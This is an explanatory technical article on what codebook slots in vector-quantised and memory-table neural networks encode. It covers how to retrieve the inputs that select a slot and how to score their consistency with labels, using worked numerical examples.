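# What a codebook slot encodes: retrieving its inputs and scoring their semantic consistency

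## What is a codebook slot, and what would it mean for one to have a meaning?

A neural network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them from one stage of computation to the next. Usually these numbers can take any value, so two inputs hardly ever produce exactly the same vector. At one or more stages, some networks replace each vector with an entry from a codebook, a finite, numbered list of vectors learned during training. A slot is one entry in the codebook. Papers also call it a code, a codeword or a memory entry.

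Codebooks are useful for compressing and generating images and sound. They also make it unusually easy to inspect what a network represents. A researcher can collect every input that selects slot 17 and look for what they share. If nearly all of them show water, the researcher could label the slot "water" and interpret later selections of it that way. Whether that label can be trusted depends partly on how the network assigns inputs to the slot.

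### Replacing a vector with its nearest neighbour

Most codebooks use the form of vector quantisation that *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced in a model called VQ-VAE. An encoder network turns the input into one vector per position, where a position is a patch of an image, a slice of a recording or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each position, the assignment rule picks the slot whose codebook vector is nearest to the encoder's vector in straight-line distance. A decoder network then has to rebuild the input from the chosen codebook vectors instead of the encoder's. In one of the paper's experiments, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels became a grid of 32 by 32 positions, each holding one of 512 slot numbers.

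In this example, a codebook has four two-dimensional vectors, with slot 1 at (1, 1), slot 2 at (4, 1), slot 3 at (1, 4) and slot 4 at (5, 5). For three inputs, the table gives the squared distance from each input's encoder vector to each slot.

| Input | Encoder's vector | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Decoder receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.25 | 11.65 | 11.05 | 37.85 | (1, 1) |
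| B | (3.2, 1.6) | 5.20 | 1.00 | 10.60 | 14.80 | (4, 1) |
| C | (2.4, 0.8) | 2.00 | 2.60 | 12.20 | 24.40 | (1, 1) |

A and C both go to slot 1, so the decoder receives (1, 1) for each and cannot tell them apart. C is closer to B (squared distance 1.28) than to A (3.25), but the boundary between slots 1 and 2 runs between C and B. A slot's activating set is the set of input positions in a given corpus that the assignment sends to it. For slot 1 that set is {A, C}, for slot 2 it is {B}, and for slots 3 and 4 it is empty.

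Suppose now that A shows water while B and C both show grass. Slot 1 then has a collision, because it holds different contents, water and grass. The codebook also has fragmentation, because it spreads the same content, grass, over slots 1 and 2.

### Training, and the slots that drop out of use

Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together so as to lower a single number, the loss. For an input x, write z for the encoder's vector and e for the nearest codebook vector. The loss is

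L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

where sg (stop-gradient) tells the training procedure to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. Van den Oord and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign; *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) gives it correctly.

The first term, the reconstruction term, is large when the decoder assigns a low probability to the true input. The second, the codebook term, pulls the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's vector. The commitment term pulls the encoder's vector towards the codebook vector, which keeps the encoder's output from drifting away or growing without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference. If the codebook is inside a network trained for another task, the loss for that task replaces the reconstruction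 term. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts codebooks inside language models and uses the models' usual next-token loss, plus a term that keeps the chosen vectors close to the ones they replace.

Choosing the nearest slot has no useful derivative, because a small change in z usually doesn't change which slot is nearest. The straight-through estimator works around this by copying the gradient unchanged from the decoder's input to the encoder's output, as if z had not been replaced. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective.

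Many implementations drop the codebook term and instead update each codebook vector e with a running average. They keep a count N and a vector sum m for each slot. After each batch, N becomes γN + (1 − γ)n and m becomes γm + (1 − γ)s, where n and s are the number and sum of the encoder vectors newly assigned to the slot, and γ is typically 0.99. The codebook vector is then set to e = m/N. In the example, the mean of A and C is (1.5, 0.75). If slot 1 normally receives two inputs per batch, its vector moves from (1, 1) to (1.005, 0.9975), a hundredth of the way to that mean.

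Slots 3 and 4 received nothing. Their N and m shrink by the same factor, so their vectors, which are the ratio of m to N, stay the same. The encoder keeps changing, though, and its outputs may move so far away that these slots are never nearest to anything again. Such slots are called dead codes. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings of digits, with 10,000 slots in each codebook. Inputs in the evaluation set selected between 11 and 3,071 slots per codebook. The codebook with 11 is at the first feed-forward layer, where slots respond to individual tokens, and the data contain only ten digits. A low count can therefore reflect how little there is to distinguish at that layer. Starting with fewer slots still reduced accuracy.

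Some designs bring dead slots back. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) learns a codebook on the internal states of a frozen language model. When a slot has gone unselected for a fixed period, the method moves it onto one of the encoder vectors that the current codebook fits worst.

Whether a slot counts as unused depends on the corpus, though, since a slot that goes unused in one dialogue may be used often in another. In *MemCode* (2026), a system that stores an agent's dialogues as slot numbers, a single dialogue used about 217 of 1,024 slots on average, while the most popular slots recurred in all ten dialogues.

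### What the meaning could be a meaning of

In the VQ-VAE, each position selects exactly one slot and contributes only that slot's number to the decoder's input. Other designs relax this, which changes what a label on a slot would describe.

Tamkin and colleagues select the k slots whose vectors are closest in direction to the incoming vector and pass on their sum. With k = 8 and 10,000 slots, the choice can carry up to 91 bits, against 14 for a single slot. A slot's label therefore describes only one part of the sum. Because the rule always picks exactly k slots, a slot can enter the sum just because no better match was left, and its activating set will then include some weak matches.

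Slots can also work in parallel. Product quantisation cuts the vector into chunks and gives each chunk its own codebook; Tamkin and colleagues tried this with 16 chunks. The module in *Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes 128 separate choices for every token, each among 16 slots. It finds the slot number from the signs of four learned projections, without searching for a nearest vector. The list of all 128 choices is the token's signature. All 4,096 slots in the two layers that the paper examines were in use, but this is a modest result because each choice has only 16 slots. The average slot must therefore take one position in sixteen, which is too many for a rare object to fill by itself.

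Residual quantisation uses a sequence of codebooks. The first approximates the vector, each later one approximates the error left by those before it, and the decoder adds up the results. Input B in the example, (3.2, 1.6), goes to slot 2 at (4, 1) and leaves a residual of (−0.8, 0.6). An input at (0.2, 4.6) goes to slot 3 at (1, 4) and leaves the same residual. Both inputs therefore select the same slot in the second codebook, although they lie far apart. A second-level slot describes a correction and may make no sense without the first-level slot.

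*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme after training to compress stored vectors in the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, fell by 3.87 points with one level and by 0.15 points with three. The later levels evidently hold detail that affects accuracy, but that is no reason to expect any one of them to hold a readable concept.

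Memory tables depart furthest from the VQ-VAE. In the designs above, the vector that decides the match is normally also the vector that the network passes on. A memory table separates the two. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) defines it as a table of N learned rows from which each input requests a few by their addresses, and the network then mixes those rows into its current state. The address may come from several sources:

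- **The text itself.** Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, compute it by hashing the last few tokens, that is, by scrambling them into a row number with a fixed formula.
- **Learned slots.** In Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, as in its successor, the slot numbers of two or three consecutive tokens together form the address.
- **Matching against keys.** *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) splits a query vector in half, compares each half with its own small codebook of keys, and returns a weighted sum of the values stored under the best pairs. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) gives the saving: about 2,000 comparisons are enough to search a million rows.

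Hashing produces cruder collisions than vector quantisation. There are far more possible token sequences than rows, so unrelated phrases land in the same row by accident rather than because the encoder placed them close together. Cheng and colleagues use several hash functions in parallel to limit the effect of these collisions. They also found that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give separate numbers to "Apple" and to "apple" with a space before it. Merging such variants shrank a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.

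Learned addresses replace the hash but are harder to train. Zheng and colleagues found that training with plain straight-through gradients did not converge, so they instead compare the row the network retrieved with the rows that other slot numbers would have retrieved. Two different contents can still produce the same slot numbers.

For any of these tables, asking what a slot means raises two questions, which can have different answers. One is which inputs lead to the slot's address, and the other is what the stored row adds to the computation.

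### Why people expect readable slots

An ordinary neuron responds at least slightly to almost every input, so listing the inputs that activate it requires choosing a threshold, and a different threshold gives a different list. Tamkin and colleagues note the concern that weak activations may carry important information that a reader would miss by looking only at strong ones. A slot is either selected or not, so the assignment rule determines its list without a threshold. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* adds that each slot can represent a particular feature of the input, independent of the other slots.

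An early result was also encouraging. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on speech without transcripts, then matched each of its 128 slots to its most likely phoneme out of 41. This matching identified 49.3% of phonemes correctly, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common one.

The on-or-off argument is weaker for memory tables, which often scale what they retrieve. Cheng and colleagues multiply the retrieved content by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on context. Chen and colleagues followed the row that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash retrieves for the words "a good". Its gate energy (the sum of the squared gates) was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason", a ratio of 57. A row is still either selected or not, but its influence varies with context, so the threshold problem comes back.

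No term in the loss requires a slot to group inputs in a way that a person could name. The codebook and commitment terms bring vectors close together regardless of what the vectors represent. The reconstruction term does encourage some coherence, because the decoder receives the same vector for every member of a slot, so a slot that mixes inputs needing very different outputs will usually make the reconstruction less accurate. But this similarity is measured by the decoder's errors, so it could be similarity in brightness, location in the frame, or some mixture of properties that has no name.

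The decoder also reads many positions at once, so a combination of slots can carry information that no single slot does. Van den Oord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the encoder and decoder could make the meaning of each slot depend on the slots before it, and that this would compress the data better. If so, minimising the loss may even favour slots that can't be interpreted individually. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, argue similarly that a game-playing agent learns to rebuild the whole image from a combination of slots, so it doesn't need to give any object its own slot. They also note that the claim of interpretability came from later authors, not from the VQ-VAE paper. Yu and colleagues, for instance, treat tokens that share a slot as sharing a facet of meaning, a reasonable working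 assumption that their training objective does not enforce.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who writes "water" next to slot 17 may be claiming any of four things:

1. The inputs in the slot's activating set are alike: they show water.
2. Like inputs reach the same slot: water goes to slot 17 and not to a dozen others.
3. Both statements hold on new data.
4. The model uses the slot accordingly, treating slot 17 as water in its later computation.

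Collisions count against the first claim, and fragmentation counts against the second. The label is informative only if both claims hold, because either is easy to satisfy alone. A slot with a single member is always coherent, and a codebook with only one slot never separates similar inputs.

The third claim matters because a codebook may have thousands of slots, and some small activating sets will look coherent by luck. A stable meaning is a description that stays accurate on inputs that nobody used to find it. A stable description can still be incomplete. One slot in *Lngram v2* is associated with giraffes. On images that Zheng and colleagues had held out, the probability of a giraffe was 21.70% when the slot was selected, against a baseline of 2.37%. The association held on these images, but the slot fires without a giraffe nearly four times in five, so "giraffe" would be a poor description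 of its activating set.

The fourth claim is about what happens after the assignment, so no list of inputs can establish it. In every corpus tested, slot 17 might receive all the water and nothing else, while the decoder uses it only to paint a region blue. Finding that out requires changing the slot and seeing what happens to the output.

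## How are the inputs that activate a slot retrieved?

To check whether the label "water" fits slot 17, a researcher first needs the inputs that activate it. The network doesn't store them, so the researcher has to run the model over a corpus and log each input that activates the slot.

### The procedure

The steps are the same for text, images and sound:

1. Fix a corpus and give every position an address, such as a document number and a place in the document.
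2. Freeze the model, including any running averages that would keep moving the codebook vectors, and run it over the corpus.
3. At every position, write down the number of the selected slot. If the model has several codebooks, note which one the number belongs to. If it selects several slots from one codebook, note their rank as well, so that weak matches are recognisable later. Skip padding and other filler.
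4. Invert the log, so that it lists positions by slot and no longer slots by position.
5. Remove duplicates from each slot's list, but keep the original count.
6. Draw a sample from each list.
7. Print each sampled hit with its surroundings, and mark the position that selected the slot.

If six positions in a row select slots 3, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3, the inverted log, like a book's index, lists positions 2 and 5 under slot 1, position 4 under slot 2, and positions 1, 3 and 6 under slot 3.

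Each list of retrieved inputs describes the model's behaviour on one corpus. In *MoME*, Li, Sigal and Liao (2026) ran a language model over about a million tokens from each of four sources. The model chooses among 12 slots at each of 144 points, for a total of 1,728 slots. It selected all but 4 of them on held-out text from its training collection, and all but 42 on Shakespeare.

Duplicates can mislead a reader, who takes repetition as evidence. Cookie notices and licence terms are common in web text, and three copies of one notice look like three independent examples of the same pattern. Neighbouring positions cause a similar problem because they share almost all of their context. Keeping only one hit per document for each slot deals with both problems. The count from before this filtering is still needed to work out how often the model uses the slot.

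With residual codebooks, it also helps to group a second-level slot's hits by their first-level slot.

### What it costs

Running the model takes most of the time. Li and colleagues measured 58,400 tokens per second for a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, including the memory. At that speed, a corpus of 100 million tokens takes about 29 minutes. Inverting the log adds little time, because slot numbers are small integers, which a computer can sort in time proportional to how many there are.

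Finding the nearest codebook vectors can slow the model. With codebooks on its attention heads, the 410-million-parameter model that Tamkin and colleagues trained generates 69% fewer tokens per second than the original. A fast search library reduces the slowdown to about 52%. These figures are for generating text. Retrieval only has to read existing text, but it involves the same search.

Storage depends on how many slots the model selects per token. A slot number out of 10,000 fits in two bytes, so a single codebook that selects one slot per token produces a 200-megabyte log for 100 million tokens. Storing the vector that the slot replaces, with 1,024 entries of 16 bits each, would take about a thousand times as much space. The larger model of Tamkin and colleagues has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, a codebook on every head, and eight selected slots per codebook, which makes 3,072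 slot numbers per token and 614 gigabytes for the same corpus.

A researcher who only wants examples can use reservoir sampling instead of storing the full log. This method keeps up to n hits per slot while the model runs. It stores the first n hits. After that, the t-th hit replaces a randomly chosen stored hit with probability n/t, so the stored hits are always a uniform random sample of all the slot's hits so far. With 100 hits per slot and eight bytes per address, a codebook of 10,000 slots needs at most 8 megabytes, however long the corpus is.

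Retrieving enough inputs is harder for rare slots. Tamkin and colleagues found that slot use in their small model trained on children's stories roughly follows a power law, with a few slots firing constantly and most hardly ever firing. A slot that fires once in a million positions yields only about 100 hits from 100 million tokens, before duplicates are removed.

### Which hits to read

Frequent slots have the opposite problem, because nobody can read several million hits. The label a researcher gives a slot can depend on which few dozen they read.

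A random sample gives every hit the same chance of appearing, so the share of water in the sample is an unbiased estimate of its share in the list. The sample can still miss less common content. If a second kind of content makes up 10% of the list, 25 random hits will contain no example of it about 7% of the time (0.9^25). With 50 hits, this falls to 0.5%.

Many researchers prefer to see the clearest examples. For a codebook, the natural choice seems to be the activating inputs whose encoder vectors lie closest to the slot's vector. In the following example, slot 17 has its vector at (0, 0), and ten image patches activate it.

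| Patch shows | Encoder's vector | Squared distance to slot 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Water | (−0.1, 0) | 0.01 |
| Water | (0, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| Water | (0, −0.2) | 0.04 |
| Road | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.20 |
| Sand | (−0.6, 0.3) | 0.45 |
| Road | (−0.6, −0.4) | 0.52 |
| Grass | (0.7, −0.4) | 0.65 |
| Grass | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.85 |
| Sand | (−0.8, 0.5) | 0.89 |

Only 40% of the hits in the list show water, but the four closest all do. A researcher who looks only at those four will call this a water slot with perfect precision. Four hits drawn at random from the list would have a 1 in 210 chance of all showing water.

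The example isn't especially contrived. The ten vectors average to exactly (0, 0), so the usual running-average update would settle there. The example only requires one kind of input to form a tight cluster near the middle, with other kinds scattered around it.

The outer six patches belong to the slot as fully as the other four, because the decoder receives (0, 0) for all ten, however close they were. Similarly, in the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, the network adds up the chosen vectors without weighting them by similarity. Closeness does affect the output in memory tables that weight each slot by how well it matches, so there is more reason to look at it. Even then, it is better to sort the list by distance and draw a few hits from each tenth, which shows both the centre and the edge.

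The habit of reading top examples is older than these codebook models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied it to ordinary language models, which have no codebook. A feed-forward layer computes

output = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are learned vectors, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Geva and colleagues treat each kᵢ as the key of a memory entry and vᵢ as its stored value. The number ReLU(x · kᵢ) then measures how strongly an input triggers the entry.

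"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 10 keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of these 160 keys, it computed how strongly every prefix of every training sentence activated the key. For example, "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and the whole sentence. Graduate students in natural language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

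The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer responds to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of the patterns concerned meaning. One key in the last layer, for instance, responds to passages about television shows.

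These results are often a starting point for reading slots, but they are weak evidence about the full set of inputs that activate a key. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input triggers between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. An average key is therefore active on 10% to 50% of all inputs, and the 25 prefixes are only the ones that activate it most strongly. Even those 25 usually contained several patterns. A codebook slot's list of activating inputs needs no cut-off, so a random sample from it is the obvious default.

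Hits can also be ranked by attribution strength, an estimate of how much the slot contributed to the output at that position. The direct method replaces the slot's vector e with a substitute e′, such as the codebook's average vector, and measures the change in the loss L. A faster approximation is (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e, which needs only one backward pass for all the positions in a text. For gated memories, the gate is a rough measure of the contribution and requires no extra computation. It can differ greatly between two hits on the same row, as it did for Chen and colleagues' "a good".

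Attribution finds the hits where the slot is most likely to affect the output, so it is a good way to choose cases for a later intervention. But like closeness, it selects an unrepresentative part of the list, which biases an estimate of what the slot contains. If a slot receives water and grass equally often but affects the output only when it receives water, attribution would mostly select the water inputs.

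### What to show around a hit

Each hit is a token position, and the token there may be uninformative without its context. Tamkin and colleagues used digit strings that are random walks through 100 numbered states, with two digits per state and a separate token for each digit. Slot 2543 in one of the feed-forward layers activates on a 0. Without context, every hit would be a 0 and the slot would be labeled "zero". Including one digit to the left shows that every hit is the 0 in 40. Another slot activates on the last digit of 489, so its hits need two digits of context.

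In ordinary prose, the selected token may not carry the relevant content. In their post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers warn that slots often fire on tokens near the relevant word, and the paper mentions one that may fire on "the" next to "quarrel". They also report that many slots in the larger model looked uninterpretable at a glance, and leave open whether people could make sense of them with more effort. Part of that effort would have to go into examining text further from the marked token.

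How much surrounding text to examine depends on what the model had available when it chose the slot. In a model that processes text from left to right, words after the selected position cannot have influenced the choice. Li and colleagues print these words in grey so that readers don't use them to explain a hit. The next token is still worth showing, because Tamkin and colleagues found that states that share a slot tend to have similar continuations. The hits may therefore be alike in what comes next.

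Ideally, the display should include all the text to the left of the token that the model had as input. Geva and colleagues split their corpus into sentences before running the model, so their annotators could read the full input. This isn't practical for a model with thousands of tokens of context, but a sentence or two is a reasonable start, and a deletion test can show whether that is enough. Geva and colleagues removed the first, last or a random token from the 50 strongest prefixes of 1,600 keys and measured the change in how strongly each prefix triggered its key. Removing the last token had a larger effect than removing the first, though the effect was smaller in the upper layers. A similar test for a slot is to remove words from the left until the assignment changes. If it never changes, the slot probably depends on the last few tokens. If it changes as soon as the previous sentence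 is removed, showing only one line would mislead readers.

Images raise the same issue in two dimensions. Each position in the VQ-VAE's 32 by 32 grid corresponds to a square of 4 by 4 pixels, but the encoder usually draws on a larger region to choose the slot there. For example, if the encoder has two layers with 4 by 4 windows that each halve the resolution, followed by two layers with 3 by 3 windows, the region that can affect one position grows from 4 pixels across after the first layer to 10, 18 and finally 26. That final region has about 42 times the area of the 4 by 4 square. In a deeper encoder, or one with attention between positions, the slot at a given position may depend on the whole image.

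Cropping the square under the position can therefore hide the reason for the choice. To find the region that mattered, one needs a number that measures how firmly the encoder's vector z belongs to its slot. The margin over the runner-up will do:

m = ‖z − e_j‖² − ‖z − e_i‖²

Here e_i is the vector of the chosen slot and e_j is the vector of the next nearest slot. In the earlier example, input A has a margin of 10.80 and input C has a margin of only 0.60, so a much smaller change would move C to another slot.

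Attribution calculates how the margin responds to each pixel. Unlike the slot number, the margin has a useful derivative. Its derivative with respect to z is 2(e_i − e_j), which standard training software can backpropagate through the encoder. The pixels with the largest values outline the region. Eaton and colleagues used attribution to crop frames from the video game Crafter when they examined an agent's slots.

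Masking is slower than attribution but easier to interpret. The researcher covers one part of the picture, runs the encoder again and checks whether the position still selects the same slot. If covering the patch itself changes nothing but covering the shoreline above it changes the slot, the selection depends on the shoreline and not on the patch. An 8 by 8 grid of masks needs 64 extra runs per hit. For 25 hits from each of 512 slots, that is 819,200 runs, compared with 12,800 backward passes for attribution.

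Both methods can produce artefacts. The encoder may respond to the grey square itself and not to what it hides, so it helps to repeat the test with blur or with a patch from another picture. The derivative describes only very small changes. It may also be close to zero for a region that matters if another region supplies the same evidence.

### Word senses in a learned memory table

Memory tables need a different log because a slot's address may have several parts. Retrieval is simpler for tables that hash the last few tokens than for a codebook, because the address depends only on the text. A researcher can therefore list everything that reaches a row without running the model. The drawback is that the table returns the same row for "python" in a passage on software and in one on snakes.

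MoME (Mixture of Memory Embeddings), by Li and colleagues, selects slots in two steps. The current token determines the row, and a learned gate then scores the slots in that row using the model's hidden state, the vector it has computed from the text so far. The module mixes the stored vectors of the highest-scoring slots and adds the result to the attention computation. The largest model uses 2 of 12 slots, selected separately for each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers. A log has to record the row as well as the slot, because slot 6 holds different vectors in the rows for "apple" and "bank".

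Li and colleagues illustrate the result with four words, each in three prompts. Two prompts use "apple" for the fruit and the third for the logo on a laptop lid. "Bank" appears twice as a financial institution and once as the edge of a river, "cell" twice in biology and once as a phone, and "python" twice as a programming language and once as a snake. For each word, the same slots receive the most weight in the two prompts that share a sense, and a different slot does in the third. In one of the financial prompts for "bank", a single slot receives 98% of the weight.

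They describe these as selected examples. Each picture shows a single head, and the head changes from word to word. For the larger model, it is in layer 5 for "apple", layer 3 for "bank" and layer 19 for "cell". If every prompt's top slot were drawn at random from 12, the probability that the first two prompts agree and the third differs would be 1/12 × 11/12, so about 11 of the 144 heads would show the pattern for any given word. Finding one head that separates two senses of "apple" is therefore weak evidence.

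Their wider, more informative check uses 670 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context, a dataset that marks whether a shared word has the same sense in both sentences. At 117 of the 144 heads, the weights over slots differed more within different-sense pairs than within same-sense pairs. At 110 heads, same-sense pairs also shared more selected slots. If routing ignored word sense, each count would be about 72, but the heads aren't independent tests because they all process the same sentences.

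The effect seems real but much smaller than it appears from the four words. Overlap differs most at head 8 of layer 11, by 0.094 on a scale where each additional shared slot counts for 0.6. Same-sense pairs there share about 0.16 more slots than different-sense pairs, out of a possible two. The sentences may be partly responsible, because in half of the pairs one of the two words had at most five tokens before it, which often leaves little to tell the senses apart.

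Head 8 of layer 11 also contributes little to the computation. A second gate controls how much of the retrieved vector the model adds, and it is nearly closed at that head. Weighting the heads by this gate ranks head 6 of layer 7 first. Li and colleagues did not test whether the choice of slot at either head affects the model's predictions.

### Slots that the model writes while reading

All of the methods above rely on a frozen model. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, the stored vectors change as the model processes a text, so a list of inputs compiled from one corpus would be out of date by the next. However, the design allows inputs to be retrieved more directly. The model processes the text in chunks, and after each chunk it adjusts the slots that each token's query retrieved so that the same query will later return something closer to the following token's vector. A researcher can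 log each write with the token that issued the query, the token after it and the surrounding text. When a later query retrieves eight slots, the researcher can look up what the model last wrote to them.

In the paper's one detailed case, the researchers hid five "needles", each a four-character ID with a six-digit number, in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The model processed the text four times and then had to produce 964876, the number for one of the IDs. For each digit, the paper prints the log entries of the top eight slots in each of layers 2 and 10.

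For the first digit, 7 of the 16 slots held the right continuation, four held the start of a different needle's number, and five held unrelated text, such as part of "bottle". For the second digit, where the query came from the 9 just produced, 13 of 16 were right. At the fifth digit, one of the retrieved slots was empty. The model still gave the correct number, which fits the paper's explanation that agreement among many slots makes up for individual errors.

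When the model was about to produce the first digit, its query came from just before the number, the same kind of position in every needle. Some of the misses were another needle's first digit, which suggests that the address reflects this position as well as the particular ID. Two of the four wrong numbers belong to none of the five needles in the text, so they are presumably left over from texts the model processed earlier.

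The log entry describes the slot only approximately, however. If only one query in the chunk used the slot, the update adds g·s·(v − v̂) to the slot's vector, where v is the target vector, v̂ is what the memory returned, g is a gate between 0 and 1, and s is the slot's share of the returned mixture. If eight slots have equal shares and g = 1, the mixture moves only an eighth of the way towards the target. Further readings bring it closer, which may be why a second reading raised accuracy from under 10% to over 50% in many of the paper's tests.

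The log entry also shows only the latest write, though earlier writes may still contribute to the slot's vector. Tokens often share slots. In stretches of 32,000 tokens from LAMBADA, the dataset that supplied the surrounding text, 83% of slot accesses went to a slot used more than once. When several tokens in a chunk retrieve the same slot, the model averages their updates, so the slot may hold a blend of several tokens even though its log entry names only one.

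## How is a slot scored when the inputs have labels?

A researcher can guess what a slot encodes by reading its retrieved inputs. Some corpora also have a label at every position, such as the topic of the sentence or the speech sound in a slice of audio, so the researcher can count how often the guess matches the labels.

Suppose a corpus has 20,000 positions, of which 1,000 are medical. Slot A fires 200 times, 150 on medical positions. Slot B fires 10,000 times, 600 on medical positions. Either slot could arguably be labeled "medical", but which one fits the label better depends on which of the common scores is used.

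### Scores for a single slot

Let N be the number of positions in the corpus, n(s) the number that select slot s, n(c) the number that have label c, and n(s, c) the number that select slot s and have label c. The last column of the table shows how a single slot holding the entire corpus would score.

| Score | Formula | Slot A | Slot B | One slot for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | n(s, c) / n(s) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
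| Recall | n(s, c) / n(c) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Lift | precision ÷ (n(c) / N) | 15 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Purity | largest n(s, c) / n(s) over all labels | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Label entropy (bits) | −Σ q log₂ q, where q = n(s, c) / n(s) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Mutual information (bits) | Σ p(s, c) log₂ [p(s, c) / (p(s) p(c))] | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0 |

Both sums run over the labels, here "medical" and "other". The sum for mutual information also runs over whether the slot fires, and in it p is a share of all N positions.

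Precision suits someone who wants to label a position "medical" whenever the slot fires. With slot A, they would be right three times out of four. They would also miss 850 of the 1,000 medical positions, but precision does not count these misses. In a corpus of medical journals, a precision of 0.75 could be worse than chance, because more than three quarters of all positions might be medical.

Slot B has higher recall, but it fires on half the corpus, so it would capture about half of the medical positions even if it fired at random.

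Lift accounts for both problems because it equals both recall divided by the slot's firing rate and precision divided by the label's frequency. Using recall and firing rate, lift is 0.15 / 0.01 = 15 for A and 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2 for B. However, lift favours rare slots, since a slot that fires on half of the corpus can't have a lift above 2. It is also unreliable for small counts. A slot that fires only once, on a medical position, has a precision of 1 and a lift of 20, both higher than A's. A high lift also doesn't mean that the label describes most of the slot's content. The giraffe slot in *Lngram v2* has a lift of about 9, although most of its hits show no giraffe.

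Purity reverses the order of A and B. B scores 0.94 and A scores 0.75, but B's most common label is "other", which nobody is interested in. That label is slightly less common in B than in the whole corpus, where it makes up 95%. Purity also depends on how finely the researcher divides the labels. If "other" were split into 20 topics that B holds in equal amounts, each would make up 4.7% of B's hits. "Medical" would then be B's most common label, and B's purity would drop to 0.06, while A's would stay at 0.75.

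Label entropy is zero when every hit has the same label, and it grows as the labels spread out. Unlike purity, it distinguishes between two slots with 75% medical hits if the rest cover one topic in the first slot and ten in the second. But it doesn't account for how common each label is in the corpus. Slot A's entropy is 0.81 bits, higher than the corpus's 0.29, because guessing "medical" when A fires is wrong a quarter of the time, while guessing "not medical" for any input in the corpus is rarely wrong.

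Mutual information compares the labels before and after we know whether the slot fired, and A's score is more than 16 times B's. But it doesn't show whether a slot favors a label or avoids it. A slot that fires only on the 10,000 positions where B does not would hold just 400 medical positions, fewer than chance, yet its mutual information would equal B's. Naming a slot therefore requires its label distribution as well as its score.

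Some researchers combine precision P and recall R into F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.25 for A and 0.11 for B. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the purpose. Someone who has to remove as much medical text as possible, and doesn't mind losing half of the corpus, would choose B despite its lower F1. Publishing the four counts is safest, since readers can calculate every score in the table from them.

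### Scores for a whole codebook

Researchers usually score a whole codebook by averaging purity over its slots, weighting each slot by how often it is used. The result is the share of positions whose label matches the most common label in their slot.

This average can rise without any improvement in the encoder. Suppose that slot A splits into two parts, the first with 140 positions, 130 of them medical, and the second with 60, 20 of them medical. The second part takes the label "other", which is right for 40 positions. The two parts are then right for 170 of 200 positions, or 0.85, where A scored 0.75. Splitting a slot can never lower the average, because each part keeps the old label unless a new one fits better. At the limit, every slot holds one item and purity is 100%, as *HuBERT* (2021) points out. A larger codebook trained from scratch does not simply split the old slots, so its purity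 could fall, but adding slots tends to raise it.

Even random assignment gives high purity when each slot has few hits. With two equally common labels and two hits per slot, about half of the slots will hold two matching labels by chance and the rest will hold one of each, so the average purity is about 0.75.

Mutual information extends to a whole codebook if s runs over all the slot numbers. Dividing it by the entropy of the labels, H(c), gives

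normalised mutual information = I(s; c) / H(c) = 1 − H(c | s) / H(c)

where H(c | s) is the label entropy within slots, weighted by use. The score is 0 if the slot number is no help in guessing the label and 1 if it determines the label. It has the same defect as purity, since one slot per position again gives a perfect 1.

A symmetric version, 2I(s; c) / (H(s) + H(c)), also includes the entropy of the slots in the denominator. *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery* (2021) prefers it because it penalises using too many units. In the medical corpus, giving each of the 20,000 positions its own slot makes H(s) 14.3 bits and the symmetric score only 0.04.

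Mutual information estimated from counts is too high on average, by roughly (K − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits for K slots, C labels and a sample of size N. For 1,024 slots and the two labels in the medical corpus, that is 0.037 bits, or 13% of the label entropy. A codebook whose slots were chosen independently of the input would still appear to explain that much. The formula fails when most slots have only a few hits, and then it is better to estimate the bias by shuffling the slot numbers among the positions and recomputing the score.

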